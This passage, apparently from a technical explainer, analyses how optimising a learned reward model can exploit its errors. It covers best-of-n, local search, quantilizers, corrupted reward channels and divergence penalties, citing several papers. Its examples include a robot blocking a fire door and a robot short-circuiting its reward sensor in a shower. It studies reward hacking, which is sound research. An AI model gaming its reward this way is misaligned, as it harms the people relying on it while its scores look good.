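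Das and colleagues construct a case in which answers to prompts have two features. For every prompt but one, the better answer is higher on the first feature and equal on the second. For the remaining prompt, the better answer is lower on the first feature and higher on the second. If the sample misses that prompt, and people choose the better answer every time, the standard method puts all the weight on the first feature. R̂ then ranks the worse answer to the missed prompt above the better one. With a million prompts and 3,000 draws, the chance of this is at least 99.4%.

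They measure loss on the worst prompt, however. Averaged over all million prompts, the loss in this example is tiny. The result matters most if a mistake on one prompt could be very harmful, or if the missed question makes up a larger share of what users ask than of the pool.

Their alternative is to ask next about the prompt and pair of answers for which the estimated difference in reward is most uncertain. In the example, the sampled prompts contain no information about the second feature, so the method soon picks the missed prompt. They prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks with this method in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. The method also did better than uniform sampling in experiments with two small language models. But it calculates uncertainty from known features, so it wouldn't lead testers to a fire door if no feature recorded one.

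For answers, problems arise when some appear in very few comparisons. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that a single comparison can mislead several related methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In their example, the data cover the best of three possible answers well but include a poor one only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the poor answer in that one comparison about 27% of the time if its reward is one point lower.

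The methods then give the poor answer too much probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, there is at least about a 10% chance that the resulting model scores more than 0.15 below the best available one. Most of the methods are meant to prevent such errors by keeping the model close to the initial model. This doesn't help enough here, because the initial model already gives all three answers the same probability. One of the methods has a guarantee when the data come from the initial model, but developers often reuse comparisons of answers from other models.

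Conversely, Rashidinejad and Tian also prove that if the initial model already favours the best answer but the data rarely include it, one unlucky comparison can make training worsen the model, with a loss of more than 0.1.

### Sampling from the optimised policy

Developers can also draw samples from the optimised policy itself:

1. Train a policy on R̂.
2. Sample what this policy does, and ask people to judge it.
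3. Add the judgments to the data, fit R̂ again and return to step 1.

In the warehouse, the first round produces a robot that stands at the fire door. Almost every moment in its new logs shows the blocked door, so a few judgments are enough to reveal an error that 3,000 draws from the old logs would probably have missed. In the million-plan problem, each round finds one bad plan. Removing 1,000 bad plans takes 1,000 rounds if they have nothing in common, but may take only a few if they share a feature that R̂ can use.

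Kim and colleagues prove that a version of DPO that draws each new batch of answers from the current model can converge very quickly. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If each batch is large enough, the first round brings the model closer to the target, the model that best balances reward against staying near the starting point. The updated model covers the target better, so the next batch is more informative. The error then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

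They also prove a lower bound for methods that use only data from the initial model. Suppose the coverage ratio is a million and the target error in the learned weights is 0.1. Ignoring constants and some smaller factors, the formulas give about 100 million comparisons for fixed data and 5 million for repeated sampling. Repeated sampling still needs a first batch about as large as the coverage ratio, because the initial model may rarely produce the answers that matter. To remove this requirement, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a distribution based on the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. The number of comparisons then no longer depends on the coverage ratio, and two rounds are enough.

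The rounds can also do harm if each one measures departures from the previous model instead of the initial one. Kim and colleagues show that the effect of the reward then builds up from round to round, until the model gives only the answer with the highest learned reward.

When the rounds are over, the developers can freeze the policy and test it on a fresh sample of its own behaviour. The coverage ratio for the chosen policy is then 1. If 3,000 independent draws show no disagreement, and disagreement can't exceed 1 on any draw, the average disagreement is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. With γ = 0.99, R̂ then overestimates the policy's return by at most 0.1 out of a possible 100.

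This is a much better result than any sample of old logs could give, but it doesn't bound regret, because R̂ may still underrate a better policy. If R̂ wrongly gives a low reward for using the goods lift, the robot never uses the lift, so its logs contain no evidence of the reward it is missing. Drawing part of each batch from a broader distribution, as Kim and colleagues do, also helps with this problem.

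Repeated sampling works only if people can judge what they see. Kim and colleagues assume that the labels reflect the true preferences, and note that otherwise the model converges to the preferences of whoever provides the labels. More rounds of sampling would only have made the simulated claw's false grasp more convincing.

Collecting data in rounds also requires mistakes that people can undo. If the first optimised plan burns down the warehouse, collecting more data afterwards won't reverse the damage. Developers can try to catch such a plan beforehand by running the policy in a simulator or reviewing its plans, but this only works if the simulator is accurate or the consequences are clear from the plan. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* suggests alternating between training and collecting more data about the reward, and stopping each round of training before the true return could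 start to fall. To know when to stop, developers need an upper bound on the angle between R and R̂, which they would have to get from data collected before the policy reached the new states.

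## Does the method of search affect how much the errors matter?

A perfect optimiser always finds whatever scores highest under R̂, however rare it is. Real systems search less thoroughly, and one that evaluates only a few plans may never come across those that R̂ overrates. Its chance of finding them depends on how many plans it evaluates and how it moves from one plan to the next.

### Keeping the best of n

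Best-of-n is one of the simplest ways to search. The system draws n candidates from a reference policy and keeps the one that R̂ scores highest. With a language model, the candidates are n answers to the same prompt, and R̂ is a reward model.

Suppose that 1,000 of the million plans are bad and that the reference policy draws plans uniformly. The bad plans have the highest learned scores, so the system picks one whenever it draws at least one in n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table assumes that the intended rewards of the other plans are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9.

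| n | Chance of picking a bad plan | Average learned reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The average disagreement ε is 0.001 in every row. As search increases, the intended reward nearly doubles, peaking at n = 31, and then collapses when search is increased much further. The learned reward rises throughout, so the collapse can't be detected from it.

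The coverage ratio explains why a small n is fairly safe. The system can't pick a plan it hasn't drawn, and by the union bound, the chance of drawing a particular plan in n attempts is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. Best-of-n therefore never has a coverage ratio above n. Sriraman and Block (2026) build their analysis on this fact in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Because the ratio is at most n, R̂ overrates the system's choice by at most nε on average, which is 0.01 for n = 10 and 0.1 for n = 100. These limits are close to the actual figures because R̂ overrates each bad pick by exactly 1.

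With a low n, the system may also miss good plans. The regret bound for best-of-n must therefore keep the term Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂), which the bound for a perfect optimiser left out. At n = 10, regret is 0.09, of which 0.08 comes from not finding a better plan and only 0.01 from the errors in R̂.

### Sampling or climbing

Best-of-n draws each candidate independently. Many other methods use local search, which starts from one candidate, makes a small change that raises the learned score, and repeats. Gradient ascent, for example, calculates which small change would raise the score fastest.

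Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, asked whether local search does worse on the intended objective than random sampling when both reach the same score on the learned objective. In his example, an AI system designs rockets. It could optimise designs for a written specification and keep producing them until a person approves one, or it could optimise for the specification and a model of human approval at the same time. Garrabrant suspected that human approval is a good guide even when people look at a very large number of sampled designs, but that local search would find designs that win approval without being any good.

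He proposed to test this by comparing points found by random sampling with points found by local search, all within a narrow band of high learned scores. Without the band, the comparison would confuse the method of search with the amount, since local search usually reaches higher scores. Best-of-n has no effect of its own within the band, because it selects only by score and so doesn't favour either of two points with the same score. Local search can favour one of them, because its path depends on the scores of the surrounding points.

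Suppose only one plan in a million is bad, and learned scores rise step by step towards it from 100,000 other plans. A local search that starts at a random plan and always moves to a higher score will end at the bad plan about 10% of the time. Best-of-n would need about 105,000 draws for the same chance. If scores don't rise towards the bad plan from other plans, local search will almost never find it. Working rockets may have many nearly working designs around them, while a design that only fools the judge may stop doing so after any small change, so local search could be the safer method there. But the coverage ratio is limited to n only for best-of-n, and a local search of 50 steps can have a ratio far above 50.

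Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague ran a version of Garrabrant's test. Their intended objective was a neural network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on random data so that its values would vary a lot from place to place. For the learned objective, they fitted a second network of the same design to the first network's values at 50 uniformly sampled points. They then sampled a million points and moved each one 50 gradient steps towards higher learned scores. They sorted the original and moved points into narrow bands of learned score and compared the two sets' intended values within each band, averaging over ten repetitions.

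At the same learned score, the moved points were fairly consistently worse than the random ones under the intended objective. But when the experimenters fitted the second network to the first's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values, the moved points did better than the random ones. As a check, they picked the best of 100 random points and found no difference from single random points with the same score.

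This experiment shows that local search can be either worse or better than sampling at the same score, depending on how developers fit R̂. With one type of tiny network and ten repetitions, it is too small to show which is more common. The two versions of R̂ also may not have had equal information, because a gradient contains a number for every input dimension and a value is only one number. The reversal makes sense, since gradient ascent follows the slopes of R̂ and errors in those slopes misdirect it. If this carries over to larger systems, judgments of small changes to the same plan might be more useful for local search than ratings of unrelated plans, although people can't usually report the gradient of what they want.

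### When unrelated errors do little harm

One reply to Garrabrant was that a system should often optimise the learned reward as hard as it can, despite the errors. The learned reward is R̂ = R + W, where R is the intended reward and W is the error. If W is unrelated to R and about equally large everywhere, a high R̂ is evidence of a high R as well as of an error in the plan's favour. The plan with the highest R̂ then still has the highest expected R.

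The argument works when R and W are independent and both follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Plans with a learned score of u then have an average intended reward of u/2. The best of ten plans has an average learned score of 2.2 and an average intended reward of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, these averages are 4.6 and 2.3. With more search, R̂ overrates the chosen plan by more, but the plan's average intended reward also keeps rising. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this overrating to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

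The average disagreement in this example is about 0.8, which is large compared with a standard deviation of 1. In the million-plan problem it was only 0.001, yet a thorough search lost everything.

Even if the errors are independent of intended reward, a moderate search can do worse than a light one. Suppose the intended rewards of all million plans range evenly from 0 to 0.9, and R̂ mistakenly gives 1,000 randomly chosen plans a bonus of 1. The average intended reward of best-of-n then rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.86 at n = 45, falls to 0.63 at about n = 1,800, and recovers to 0.89 at n = 100,000. With 1,800 draws, the system typically has one or two plans with the bonus and has to take one, however poor it is. With 100,000 draws, it has about 100 and picks the best. A perfect optimiser would lose almost nothing, as the reply predicts.

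If errors have no upper limit and are occasionally extreme, the largest error can be so far above the rest that it alone determines which plan is chosen, and that plan is then no better than average.

The least realistic condition for a learned reward is that errors are equally large everywhere, because R̂ is usually less accurate for plans unlike those in its training data. Suppose 1% of plans are unusual in this sense. Intended rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, but the error's standard deviation is 0.1 for familiar plans and 5 for unusual ones. The table shows the average results for the best plan of each kind in a sample of 10,000.

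| | Learned score | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring of about 9,900 familiar plans | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Best-scoring of about 100 unusual plans | 12.8 | 0.5 |

The system therefore nearly always picks an unusual plan and misses most of the reward it could have had. The errors are still as likely to be negative as positive, but search selects the positive ones, and the largest are where R̂ is least reliable. If unusual plans are also worse on average, say by 2, the chosen plan has an intended reward of about −1.5, which is worse than picking at random.

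Errors can also depend on R itself. If R̂ counts parcels and ignores damage, the robot can raise its score by throwing parcels instead of carrying them. The highest-scoring plans will then include many of the most damaging ones, so a high score is no longer good evidence of a high intended reward.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the condition that the learned reward of each answer equals its expected intended reward given all the available data. Under this condition, the expected learned reward equals the expected intended reward for any policy that chooses on the basis of those data, whatever the method of search. In the example with unusual plans, meeting the condition means dividing the scores of unusual plans by 26 and those of familiar plans by 1.01. The best unusual plan then scores 0.5, and the system picks a familiar plan.

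Choosing the right divisors requires knowing which plans are unusual and how large the errors are on those plans, but the data contain few of them. The equality also holds only on average over the situations that the developers consider possible. If they haven't considered that R̂ might reward a blocked fire door, the calculation won't correct for that error.

### Rise and fall

In the table for 1,000 bad plans, the intended reward rose and then fell. Khalaf and colleagues study when this must happen. If all plans are ranked by learned reward from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), the rank u of the plan that best-of-n picks has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so increasing n steadily shifts probability towards the top of the ranking.

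If the average intended reward rises with rank to a single peak below the top and then falls, the average intended reward of best-of-n also has a single peak as n grows. That peak may come at n = 1, in which case any search lowers the average intended reward. If the intended reward keeps rising to the top rank, more search always helps. If it first falls and then rises, best-of-n can do the same. The result covers several methods that shift probability up the ranking in a similar way, including one that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution.

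Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded intended reward, but this is too broad. The example with the random bonus is a counterexample, since its intended reward rises, falls and rises again as n grows. The intended reward follows the same pattern as rank increases, dropping where the plans with the bonus begin. Their title for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", also overstates the result, because a rise followed by a fall is only one of the four patterns they describe.

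Which pattern occurs depends partly on whether the highest-ranked plans are better or worse than those just below them. A uniform sample of 3,000 plans contains only about three from the top 0.1% of the ranking, so it is poor evidence of how those plans compare. Khalaf and colleagues give a method for finding the best value of n, but it needs intended rewards for a sample of scored answers that includes enough high-scoring ones.

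They also show that errors at the top of the ranking alone are enough to cause the pattern. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the learned reward correct except for the highest-scoring answers, where the intended reward fell as the learned one rose. With errors in only the top 5%, once n reached about 50, best-of-n did noticeably worse than a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring candidates. The softer rule's expected intended reward was about 10% higher.

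### Regret bounds for best-of-n

The limit nε uses the average size of the errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the root-mean-square error e instead, measured on answers from the reference policy. They compare best-of-n with any chosen comparator, such as a policy that picks at random from the best 1% of answers. C is the comparator's average coverage ratio, which is 100 in this example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and n is large enough compared with C, then up to a constant factor

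regret ≤ C × ln(1/e)/n + √(n × e²).

The first term is the loss from searching too little, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from selecting answers that the learned objective scores wrongly, and it grows with n. The second term follows from the fact used earlier, that best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n.

Suppose e is 0.001, the value that a single bad plan in a million would give. If C is 100 and we ignore the constant, the bound is lowest at about n = 12,000, where it is 0.17. If the comparator's largest coverage ratio is also 100, as it is for the policy that picks from the best 1%, a better bound is available, which is about 0.03 at n = 700. But a comparator that always picks the single best plan has a ratio of a million, and the same formula then gives a bound above 1, which is useless. So the guarantee is good only if people are satisfied with a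 target that the reference policy already reaches fairly often.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the rising term reflects a real limitation of best-of-n. For any n, they construct a case where its regret grows in proportion to √(n × e²), apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of n, its worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to e^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a regret proportional to e. For e = 0.001, these are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and the coverage ratio. Huang and colleagues achieve the better rate by penalising a policy for making answers much more likely than the reference policy does.

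Huang and colleagues prove that any method that draws answers from the reference policy and scores them has a regret of at least ¼√(C × e²), or 0.0025 in the example, for some pair of objectives and some comparator. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) compares a version of best-of-n that adds random noise to the scores against this lower limit. The paper's own regret bound assumes that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution under the reference policy. This rules out a reward model that is exactly right almost everywhere and completely wrong on a few answers, as in the million-plan problem.

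Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion because they measure success differently. They use the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is better under R than a random answer from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They measure error as the share of random pairs of answers that R and R̂ rank differently, counting a pair as half if only one of the two ranks it as a tie. In the million-plan problem with 1,000 bad plans, this share is about 0.2%. The loss in win rate is at most about n times this share (ignoring a logarithmic factor), plus a term that is small if the comparator rarely picks any answer more than n times as often as the reference policy does. With the right n, no other method can guarantee a much better result, but a large n can still ruin the result.

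Win rates suit language models, whose reward models are usually trained on comparisons, but they ignore how bad an answer is. A plan that achieves slightly less than every alternative loses every comparison, just as a plan that burns down the warehouse would. The comparisons also have to use the intended objective. Jain and colleagues note that when the comparisons use R̂ instead, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, or 99.9% for n = 1,000, even if its intended reward is collapsing.

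These upper bounds for ordinary best-of-n all get worse once n is large, because they are based on an average error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) instead gives a bound that depends on the largest error in the reward model and stays finite for any n. This bound is useful if R̂ is never far wrong. If R̂ gives a worthless plan the highest possible score, the largest error is 1 and the bound does not rule out the system losing everything.

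### What happens with trained reward models

Researchers can't easily measure regret with human judges, who would have to judge an enormous number of answers. Instead, they usually use a setup from experiments that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published in 2022, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the intended objective. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and researchers fit smaller reward models to the labels. They then optimise against a small model and track the gold score. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score rose at first and fell once optimisation had gone far enough. Rafailov and others found the same rise and fall in 2024 for methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

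Huang and colleagues did not need a gold model because they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They used a public reward model to choose among answers from several language models. As the number of candidate answers, n, grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the learned reward of the chosen answers kept rising.

Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and a gold model trained on human preferences. Their small reward models had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. In some of these noisy runs, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the theorem. Where a small model disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best policy was the reference policy with no search.

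In the most recent measurements, from September 2026, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For each one, they found the n with the highest average gold score and recorded the improvement over a single random answer.

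This peak improvement grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, the formula a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A formula with log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from the square-root formula was not statistically significant. For the two larger models with error-free labels, the square-root formula did better in the tests. Under both formulas, each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of data.

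Their theory gives a reason for this. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the system has no information about the others. If the intended rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and all the answers are relevant to the prompt, no method of search can gain more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)) on average. The limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The gold scores in the experiment were not exactly Gaussian, but the predicted curve fitted well.

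Aouad and colleagues also compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, which picks each answer with a probability that grows exponentially with its learned score. Tilting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The peak improvement followed the same curve, with an almost identical fit. This suggests that the method of search makes little difference as long as it only selects among answers from the reference policy.

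This result is much weaker evidence about local search. Both methods chose from the same 8,192 answers per prompt, so neither could reach an answer that the reference policy would produce once in a billion attempts. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in many small steps, and each step can make the next unusual answer more likely. Aouad and colleagues list training a policy, and using human preferences instead of a gold model, as future work.

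## Can a limit on optimisation make sampled agreement sufficient?

A light search does little harm because it can't make any plan much more likely than it was under the reference policy. Developers can impose the same limit by letting the system optimise R̂ only up to a chosen distance from that policy. If the testers drew their sample from the reference policy, their findings carry over to the optimised system to an extent that depends on how the developers measure the distance.

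### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the plans in a reference distribution by learned reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and with a very small q it is close to a full maximiser.

Let D(x) be the probability of plan x under the reference distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each probability in it by q to make them add up to 1. Every other plan gets 0. Therefore

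Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every plan x.

For any cost c(x) that is never negative, it follows that

Σₓ Q(x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σₓ D(x) × c(x).

A quantilizer's coverage ratio is at most 1/q, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution. This bound doesn't depend on which plans are costly, so it holds even if the costly plans all rank at the top. If the cost is |R(x) − R̂(x)|, the learned objective overrates the quantilizer's choice by at most ε/q on average.

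The table applies this to the million-plan problem with 1,000 bad plans and a uniform reference distribution. The intended rewards of the other plans are again spread evenly from 0 to 0.9.

| q | Plans it picks from | Chance of a bad plan | Average learned reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
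| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The bound gives exactly these chances because every bad plan ranks at the top. At q = 0.001 it allows a 100% chance of a bad plan, so it rules nothing out, and the system does lose everything.

No other rule with the same limit on the coverage ratio achieves a higher learned reward, since the quantilizer gives the best-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows. This leads to a bound on regret relative to an ideal quantilizer that has the same q but ranks plans by R. Both quantilizers give each plan a probability between 0 and D(x)/q, so these probabilities differ by at most D(x)/q. By the same steps as for a perfect optimiser, the ideal quantilizer's average intended reward is higher by at most ε/q. At q = 0.1, this bound is 0.01 and the actual difference is about 0.008.

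Regret compared with the single best plan can be much larger. Good plans are common in this example, so the ideal quantilizer with q = 0.1 falls only about 0.05 short of the best plan. But if just one plan in a million solves the problem, that quantilizer picks it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. As with best-of-n, the method therefore suits tasks that the reference policy already does well fairly often.

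### Setting the limit from the test

Developers can calculate q from the test result. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) divide ε, the average error under a trusted reference distribution, by the risk the developers will accept. If 3,000 draws from that distribution contain no errors, ε is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. Developers who will accept an average overestimate of 0.01 can then set q to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

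Together with the rule of three, this shows how much sampling a given amount of optimisation requires. With an accepted risk of a, the number of clean draws is

n ≈ 3/(q × a).

For a risk of 1%, 3,000 draws with no disagreement allow q = 0.1, and 30,000 allow q = 0.01. Picking the top plan in a million would take 300 million draws. If some draws show disagreement, the developers may not be able to optimise at all. For example, if the mean disagreement in 3,000 draws is 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality only limits ε to 0.032, which is above the accepted risk even at q = 1.

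A more detailed test can allow a better choice than a quantilizer makes. Suppose 1% of plans are unusual, and separate tests limit the average disagreement to 0.2 on these and 0.001 on the familiar ones. All the unusual plans score about 0.95. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks among them, which guarantees an average intended reward of 0.75. If the system instead picks from an equal number of the best familiar plans, with an average score of 0.89, the error is at most about 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.79. The best distribution here skips the highest-scoring plans because their intended rewards are too uncertain. More generally, developers can start from a model of how uncertain each reward is, use a test to limit that model's average error, and choose the probabilities that give the best worst-case result within that limit.

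All of this requires the testers and the quantilizer to use the same distribution. If the testers check records of human work, but the quantilizer draws from an AI model that imitates people, the model may produce plans that no person would. If the model produces some kind of plan ten times as often as people do, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose that kind 100 times as often as people do.

The reference policy must also be safe enough, because the bound is a multiple of its risk. If people who follow it burn down the warehouse once in 10,000 plans, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so once in 1,000. A reference policy of random movements might be harmless, but the best tenth of random movements wouldn't deliver any parcels. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how developers would estimate its average error. Developers can estimate the error by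 sampling if the human judgments are correct, but sampling doesn't give them a trusted distribution.

They also warn that raising the accepted risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the average learned reward rises from 0.86 to 1 as q falls from 0.1 to 0.001, so developers who watch only that number will keep raising the accepted risk.

### When a few rewards are corrupt

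*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The observed reward corresponds to R̂. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's worst-case regret is its highest regret across the possible environments.

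Their first theorem shows that if the true reward function and the pattern of corruption can be anything, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another that has the same observed rewards but a true reward of 1 − R instead of R. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that does better in one does worse in the other. Avoiding this result requires an assumption that connects the observed rewards to the true ones, such as a limit on ε.

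Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier:

- At most k states are corrupt, and the rest show their true reward.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes.
- High rewards are common. For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states has a reward below δ, so at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more.

Even under these assumptions, a maximiser can fail almost completely. Let N be the number of states that the designers have not made safe from corruption. For any k from 2 to N, there is a class of environments meeting the assumptions in which an agent that maximises observed reward has a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/N per step. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward has the same regret, for almost any prior beliefs.

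For example, suppose ten rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent prefers the room that shows 1. In one possible environment, that room is really worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt, but the agent gets 0.9 less than the best available reward at every step, and nothing it can observe would reveal the mistake.

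Random choice does much better under the same assumptions. Suppose the agent explores every state, picks one at random from all those that show at least δ, and stays there. If there are S states in total and δ is 1 − √(k/S), its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(k/S))².

With 0.1% of states corrupt, δ is about 0.968. At least 3.2% of the states are worth that much, so at most about one in 32 of the states the agent picks from is corrupt. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968 ≈ 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06. Picking at random helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers. It would not help if corruption affected states at random.

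The benefit of randomising depends on what the agent randomises over. If thousands of routes through the warehouse end at the fire door and only one ends at the right shelf, a random choice among high-scoring routes nearly always leads to the door. Everitt and colleagues therefore give a general version for agents that can't stay in one state. The agent finds policies that collect their observed reward from separate sets of states, then chooses one with probability proportional to the size of its set. If the sets contain M states in total and each policy earns an observed reward of at least δ from its own set, with every state in the set contributing at least an equal share of δ, regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − k/M) per step. The bound is often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling earns little in any one state. The method also requires the agent to evaluate every policy,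 so it isn't practical.

Their experiments used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. With four goal tiles, a standard reinforcement learning method earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while a quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one goal tile, the quantilizing agent earned 0.05 at the same threshold and 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2. The theorem doesn't apply to this grid because most tiles have a low true reward, which violates the third assumption.

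Another remedy is to let the agent learn about each state from other states. If it can learn from more than 2k others, at most k of which give false reports, a majority vote reveals the true reward. For example, a house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. This works only if the errors depend on where the agent is when it asks. If people everywhere share the same misconception, all the votes can be wrong.

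### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer's guarantee covers one choice, and most systems make many. If each choice has a 1% risk of being a bad plan, 100 independent choices have a 63% chance of including at least one. To keep the total risk near 1%, the developers would have to reduce the risk of each choice to about 0.01%. With q = 0.1, that takes about 300,000 clean draws.

The limit on optimisation can be weaker when choices form a sequence. If the warehouse robot quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.1, it can make each action up to ten times as likely as the reference policy would. Over ten steps, it can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the ratio for the whole sequence at 10, it would need a q of about 0.79 at each step, which leaves very little room to choose.

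Quantilizing whole plans avoids this multiplication. The robot can still react to events, because a plan can include instructions for them. But people have to judge whole plans, which takes much longer than judging single actions, and a good plan of many steps may be extremely rare in the reference distribution.

### Penalising departures from the reference policy

A system can also optimise R̂ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, instead of picking at random from the top. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this approach based on the correlation between the learned and intended rewards.

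Let d₀ be the occupancy of the reference policy and d that of the new policy. Shift and rescale R and R̂ so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under d₀, and call the results z and ẑ. The correlation r, which must be positive, is the average of z × ẑ under d₀. The proof has four steps:

1. Let e = ẑ − rz, the part of the learned reward that the intended reward doesn't account for. Under d₀, e has an average of 0 and an average square of 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
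2. Under the new policy, the average of e is Σ d × e. This equals Σ (d − d₀) × e, because Σ d₀ × e is zero.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists of factors. Here it gives Σ (d − d₀) × e ≤ √(Σ d₀ × e²) × √(Σ (d − d₀)²/d₀).
4. The first root is √(1 − r²). The sum under the second is the chi-squared divergence, written χ².

Since the average of e is the average of ẑ minus r times the average of z, rearranging gives

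average of z ≥ (1/r) × [average of ẑ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The averages are under the new policy, so the left-hand side is the new policy's improvement over the reference policy in intended reward, measured in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence equals the new policy's average coverage ratio minus 1, which is 1/q − 1 for a quantilizer.

In the million-plan problem with 1,000 bad plans, r is 0.993. At q = 0.1, the bound guarantees an improvement of 1.21 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 1.53. At q = 0.001, it permits a fall of 1.74, and the actual fall is 1.73. So a correlation of 0.993 is consistent with losing everything, and the bound could hardly be tighter for a system that departs this far from the reference.

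Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training goal of maximising the average learned reward minus λ√χ². The theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of R̂ under the reference policy. Developers have to estimate r from a sample of human judgments. If 3,000 draws miss all the bad plans, the estimate is r = 1 and the penalty vanishes, so the system is free to pick a bad plan. For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, developers have to use the lowest correlation consistent with the sample. In this example, that means allowing for up to 1,000 bad plans.

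A lower bound above zero shows that the new policy is better than the reference. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. The bound also gives no guarantee for a policy that visits states the reference never visits, even if that policy is much better.

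### Why a KL penalty is weaker

Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. This is the average of the logarithm of the coverage ratio, so it penalises rare answers much less than the chi-squared divergence does. If a policy gives a 1% probability to an answer that the reference produces once in a million attempts, and otherwise imitates the reference, its KL divergence is only about 0.08, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100.

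The kind of limit matters even when no error exceeds 1. In the million-plan problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, and picks a bad plan 1% of the time. The policy with the highest learned reward at the same KL divergence picks a bad plan about 15% of the time.

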